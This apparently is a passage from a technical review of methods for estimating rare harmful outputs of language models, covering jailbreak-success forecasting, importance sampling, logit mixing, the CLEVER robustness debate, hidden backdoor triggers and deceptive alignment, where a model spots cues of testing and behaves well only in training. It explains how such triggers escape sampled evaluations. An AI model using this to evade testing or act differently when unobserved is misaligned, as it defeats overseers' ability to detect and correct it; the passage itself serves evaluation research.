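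Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, by up to 6 percentage points, so requests usually succeeded in somewhat fewer attempts than the formula predicted. A likely reason is that the fitted curves had too many requests with success probabilities near zero. An error of a few percentage points can also be a large relative error in the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. In one case, Feng and colleagues forecast that 3.6% of requests would still not have succeeded after 1,000 attempts, but the actual share was 1.3%.

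With 50 attempts per request instead of 100, the error for 1,000 attempts was still only 2.3 points. The number of requests also matters, because the variance of the estimated α is inversely proportional to it. With 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

The exponent α also helps explain why the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. An evaluation with one attempt per request would therefore have ranked the two methods incorrectly for a persistent attacker. Feng and colleagues caution that α and β describe a particular combination of requests, attack method, model and judge, so they may change if any of these does.

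These are good results for extrapolating by a factor of 10 or 20, but they provide little evidence about rare behaviour, because in every combination most requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts. The model also assumes that attempts at the same request are independent, which would be false for an attacker who learns from each failure.

### Measuring each query with fewer answers

An evaluator can try to measure each query's probability more accurately instead of modelling noisy counts. Angell and colleagues do this by importance sampling from a model they have altered to misbehave more often. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 answers from the unaltered model would include no misbehaviour about 95% of the time.

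The estimate is probably still rough. The usual saving in samples is a factor of 10 to 20, so 500 weighted samples would be equivalent to 5,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, that many ordinary answers would contain an average of 0.5 to 1 hits, which is enough to suggest the order of magnitude but not much more.

The altered model has to stay close to the original, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the ratios vary independently. If they typically vary by 5%, 500 weighted samples are as informative as about 300 equally weighted ones. At 10% they are as informative as about 70, and at 20% as less than one, because a few very large weights dominate the average.

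Reweighting keeps each query's estimate right on average, but if an evaluator selects the ten highest of 10,000 estimates, those ten will still tend to be too high. When the weights vary a lot, most estimates are too low and a few are much too high, and those few are likely to be in the top ten. Drawing new samples for the selected queries would help here too.

The logit-mixing method of Pernice and Aranguri extrapolates along a straight line for each request. If w is the original model's share of the mix with the version that rarely refuses, they assume that

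log₁₀(probability of a harmful answer) = c + d·w,

so the probability falls exponentially as w rises. The forecast for the original model is the value at w = 1. They look for the mix at which about half the answers are harmful, then raise w in steps of 0.05, sampling between 13 and 100 answers at each step. They stop at the first step with no harmful answers and fit the line to the steps before it.

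A simple case shows why the line might be straight. Suppose the outcome depends on a single choice between two tokens, one leading to a refusal and the other to a harmful answer. In the mixed model, the gap between their logits changes linearly with w. When the harmful token is unlikely, its log probability is almost equal to that gap, so it changes linearly too. The curve flattens once the harmful token becomes likely, and Pernice and Aranguri leave out mixes where at least half the answers are harmful.

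The line can give the wrong probability if there is more than one way to reach a harmful answer. Suppose that half the answers are harmful at w = 0.4, and that the main route to them becomes ten times rarer with each increase of 0.1 in w. A second route accounts for only one answer in 1,000 at w = 0.4, but it takes an increase of 0.5 to become ten times rarer. With 100 answers per step, the evaluator would see almost no answers from the second route. The line would give a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the original model, but the true value would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵, more than 100 times higher.

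Because of the stopping rule, chance also affects which steps are included in the fit. If the true rate at some step is 0.005, 100 answers contain no hits 61% of the time, and the evaluator leaves that step out. When the step stays in, its measured rate averages 0.013, about 2.5 times the true rate. This raises the far end of the line, which tends to make the forecast too high.

The published 30-fold saving applies to ranking requests by risk, so it may not reflect either error. Pernice and Aranguri give no comparable figure for the accuracy of the probabilities.

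## Rare triggers that leave no trace in the sample

All the methods so far extrapolate from near misses, such as an input that raised the target token's logit or a query that drew a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. But a model can have a separate mechanism for misbehaving that ordinary inputs do not activate at all. A sample with no triggering input contains no trace of this mechanism, so fitting a curve to the sample cannot reveal it.

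### One query in a million

In the worked example for the Gumbel-tail method, one query in 1,000 had an elicitation probability above 10⁻³, and extrapolating the straight line gave an elicitation probability of 0.054 for the worst of a million queries. Suppose one query in a million contains a trigger that raises its elicitation probability to 0.9, while the rest still follow the line.

If one query in a million contains the trigger, a test set of 1,000 queries has a 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.1%, chance of including a triggering query. In the other 99.9% of tests, the scores and the fitted line are exactly what they would be if the trigger did not exist. A deployment of a million queries has a 63% chance of including a triggering query.

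The size of the error depends on how risk is measured. Extrapolating the line gives about one query in 100 billion with an elicitation probability above one half. The true share is one in a million, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 100,000. Aggregate risk changes much less, because the top thousandth of ordinary queries already produces about three harmful answers per million queries and the trigger adds only 0.9. The trigger would matter far more in a safer model. If ordinary queries produced only 0.003 harmful answers per million, an evaluator would forecast a 0.3% chance of at least one harmful answer in a million queries, but the true chance would be 59%.

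Choosing a different curve would not help. The model with the trigger and the same model without it give identical results on 99.9% of test sets, so any estimator that uses only those results must return the same answer for both. Both models would also pass the usual checks on a tail's shape. After a thousand queries without a trigger, the evaluator can safely conclude only that triggering queries probably make up less than three in a thousand, which is the bound from simple counting.

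### The CLEVER score

Researchers who study image classifiers had a similar dispute in 2018. A small change to an image, often invisible to a person, can make a classifier give the wrong label. A successful attack shows that a change of a certain size is enough, but a smaller change might also work. A safety guarantee requires a size below which no change can work.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derived such a distance from the slope of the classifier's output. Let g(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of some other class, much like the gap between two logits. The label changes to the other class only if g falls to zero. If g never changes by more than L per unit of distance within a radius R of the original image x₀, then no change smaller than

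min(g(x₀)/L, R)

can bring it there. With a gap of 6 and a maximum slope of 12, for instance, the safe distance is 0.5. If the evaluator wrongly takes the maximum slope to be 3, the formula gives 2, which is four times too far.

L is the steepest slope anywhere in a region with up to 150,528 dimensions, which is too large to search exhaustively. Weng and colleagues instead drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image and recorded the steepest slope in each batch. They fitted the Weibull distribution from extreme value theory, which has a fixed upper limit, to the 500 maxima and used the estimated limit as L. They called the resulting distance the CLEVER score.

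For nearly all images, the curve fitted well enough that a standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject it. On two of three large networks, the score was below the size of the smallest successful attack for at least 96% of images, as a lower bound should be. On the third, Inception-v3, the score was above that size for up to 25% of images in one set of tests, though Weng and colleagues say the differences were fairly small.

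### Goodfellow's staircase

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed how a classifier could get an excellent CLEVER score without being robust. Suppose we round each pixel value up to the nearest 1/255 before passing it to an easily fooled network. The images look the same, and an attacker can still fool the network with small changes. But the network's output is now flat except where it jumps. A random point almost never falls on a jump, so every sampled slope is zero and the network appears perfectly robust.

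The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. This makes the maximum slope finite, but samples still miss it if the ramps are narrow enough. Suppose each image has 3,072 pixel values, as in one of the data sets that Weng and colleagues used, and ramps take up one trillionth of each step. Across all 512,000 sampled points, the chance that even one pixel value lands on a ramp is about 0.2%. The slope on a ramp is a trillion times what it would be without rounding. Narrower ramps raise the true maximum and make it harder to find.

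This is the same problem as in the mixture example, with ramps in place of triggering queries. Extreme value theory describes the largest values in a very large sample, but it does not guarantee that 512,000 points are enough to include the rare steep ramps.

Goodfellow calls this gradient masking and notes that it can happen by accident. For example, some networks contain units whose output levels off at high inputs, and a computer may round the tiny slopes there to exactly zero. He worries most that an evaluator who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

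### The reply and later work

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that they meant the score for network designers, who know how their network processes an input. A designer can keep the rounding when running the network but ignore it when computing slopes, since rounding barely changes the image. They tested this on a 121-layer network with two kinds of masking (coarser colour values and JPEG compression). The average scores were 19% to 28% lower than without masking, so the masking no longer made the network look more robust. They concluded that this remedied Goodfellow's concerns.

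The reply deals with rounding that the evaluator knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that the method might work if the user knew what caused the missing slopes and could remove it, so his point about silent failures still stands. Weng and colleagues also argue that sampling many points helps to escape regions where slopes are masked, but this works only if the masking is local, and a staircase masks them across the whole input space. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise concludes that CLEVER has a soundness problem.

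The score can be accurate on ordinary networks. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER's estimates of the maximum slope with guaranteed values on networks small enough to analyse completely. In one set of experiments, the estimates were about 1% too low on average, with some outliers. On a tiny network, in a region chosen to be difficult, the estimate was 13% too low. These results are little evidence that the score is accurate on masked networks, just as accurate forecasts for ordinary queries are little evidence that a model has no hidden trigger.

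In the same month as Goodfellow's note, several of the CLEVER researchers published a method that gives guarantees. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes CLEVER as an estimate "without certificates" and calculates bounds from the network's weights instead. The method first finds the range of inputs that each unit can receive across the region around the image. If a unit's input y lies between −1 and 3, for example, its ReLU output must lie between 0.75y and 0.75y + 0.75. Combining these limits layer by layer bounds the final output at every point in the region, sampled or not. The same reasoning would handle Goodfellow's staircase, because rounding never moves a pixel value by more than 1/255.

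On small networks, the guaranteed distances were about a third to a half of the exact ones. The method could handle networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 units, which are tiny compared with language models. CLEVER remains in the literature as an estimator, and the 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* includes it.

### When deployment differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that failures could be more common in deployment if the two distributions differ. They think data from a beta test can partly solve this, but not if queries change over time. They also warn that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, which is the problem in the mixture example.

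A trigger's frequency can change greatly over time. Suppose the trigger is an unusual phrasing that appears in one in a million queries during testing. Someone then posts it online as a way around the model's safeguards, and its share rises to one in a thousand. At ChatGPT's scale, the number of triggering queries would rise from 2,500 to 2.5 million a day.

Continued monitoring would help, because a fresh sample of 1,000 queries would now include the trigger 63% of the time, and a developer who regularly refitted the line would soon see a query far above it. But monitoring finds a trigger only after users have started to send it, which is too late if a single occurrence would be catastrophic.

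Wu and Hilton are concerned with a harder case, deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in real use and behaves well only in training. A random sample of test inputs, however large, would then reveal nothing wrong. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gives the example of a model that checks whether the year is 2032 and behaves normally until it is. Testers could change the dates on the news articles they show it, but a capable model might detect other details that do not fit, such as the president's name.

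Hilton suggests randomising the details that the testers cannot predict. If there are enough random combinations, at least one should convince the model. If a convincing document needs six details to be right and each random guess has a 1% chance, one document in 10¹² will be convincing. No one could find it by sampling, but a good enough estimator might still detect that the probability of misbehaviour was not zero. The testers would then need only a distribution that includes a triggering input, and would not have to find the input itself.

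Wu and Hilton describe this as making the input distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input some probability. The result would not be a forecast of how often the model will misbehave. If the wide distribution gives every deployment input at least w times the probability it has in deployment, then

Pr(catastrophe in deployment) ≤ Pr(catastrophe under the wide distribution) / w.

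An estimate of 10⁻¹² would be very reassuring if w were one in ten, but if w were 10⁻¹², it would be compatible with a catastrophe on every deployment input. The testers would probably not know w, so they would have to treat any probability clearly above zero as a warning. Wu and Hilton therefore say that catastrophe must be defined so strictly that the model could never meet the definition by accident. Otherwise, a few accidents on strange random inputs could hide the signal.

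### What the last activation can show

GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS all use activations or logits from the end of the network. Whether they could detect the 2032 trigger depends on how much information about the six details reaches that point.

Suppose first that the last activation records each detail separately. QLD might then combine a sample that has some of the details right with another that has the rest right. But even if QLD's two parts divided the six details evenly, each part would need three correct guesses, which have a joint probability of one in a million. Neither half would probably appear in 65,536 samples, so QLD would return zero. With four details, each half would appear about six or seven times, and recombining them would give roughly the right answer of 10⁻⁸.

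The model could also check the details earlier in the network and pass on only the result. For example, let m be the number of correct details, and let one unit compute

ReLU(m − 5.5).

The output is zero unless all six details are right, so five correct details give the same output as none. If later layers receive no other information about the details, the last activations on the sampled inputs are the same as in a model without the trigger. QLD then has no trace of the trigger to recombine, and GA-AMLS fits the same distribution as it would without the trigger. A better tail fit would not help, for the same reason as in the mixture example.

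The information still exists inside the network. In 65,536 samples, m would be 1 about 3,700 times and 2 about 94 times. An evaluator who also looked at this unit's input could see that m varies, and could learn from the weights that the unit switches on above 5.5. But fitting a normal curve to m would give a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁰ that the unit switches on. To get the right answer, the evaluator has to recognise that m is a sum of six separate checks and multiply their frequencies.

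### Estimates from the weights

Deriving estimates from the weights is attractive here because the unit that checks the six details is part of the network whether or not any sampled input activates it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses deceptive alignment as a case where adversarial training might fail. Importance sampling could fail there too, because it also needs a triggering input. The paper proposes methods that do not depend on running the model on particular inputs.

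In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims for an algorithm that calculates the probability from a description of the network's structure. The description may be as large as the network and impossible for a person to understand. ARC's conjecture, which it calls the matching sampling principle, is that such an algorithm should exist for anything random sampling can estimate, and should be at least as accurate as sampling.

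An algorithm could match the average squared error of sampling and still miss every rare trigger, so matching it would not be enough. If an event has probability p, an estimate from n samples has an average squared error of about p/n. Always answering zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/n. Hilton says the strongest versions of the conjecture would require the algorithm to outperform any sampling method, including importance sampling.

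Finding the structure is also a problem. Hilton acknowledges that it may be impossible to tell efficiently whether a network contains a backdoor, a deliberately planted hidden trigger. ARC may therefore have to point out the backdoor in the advice it plans to give its estimators. Similarly, in the reply to Goodfellow, the evaluator had to know about the rounding before correcting for it. But ARC hopes to build up the advice during training, so nobody would have to discover the trigger afterwards.

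So far, cumulant propagation and ARC's other methods have outperformed sampling only on small networks with random weights, which have no learned triggers. The theoretical case for using the weights is strong, but no one has shown that such a method can detect a hidden trigger in a trained language model.

### Testing with planted triggers

Some triggers might still leave a trace in the sample. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so part of a trigger could slightly raise the probability of a harmful answer without making it likely. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with a planted trigger and one without, and comparing their logits on the same ordinary queries. They could then add the trigger one word at a time and see whether the elicitation score rises gradually or jumps at the last word.

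No test of tail-fitting described so far used a model with a planted trigger. The closest is Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, but they used examples of the rare effective attacks in training, which an evaluator would not have for an unknown trigger.

Even if partial triggers did raise the score, the Gumbel-tail method could easily miss the increase. Suppose half of a trigger raises the probability of a harmful answer from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹¹. Anyone comparing the two copies of the model would notice this hundredfold increase. But in the worked example, the ten highest scores in a sample of 1,000 come from queries with probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ or more. A query containing the partial trigger would score far below them, so it would not change the fitted line.
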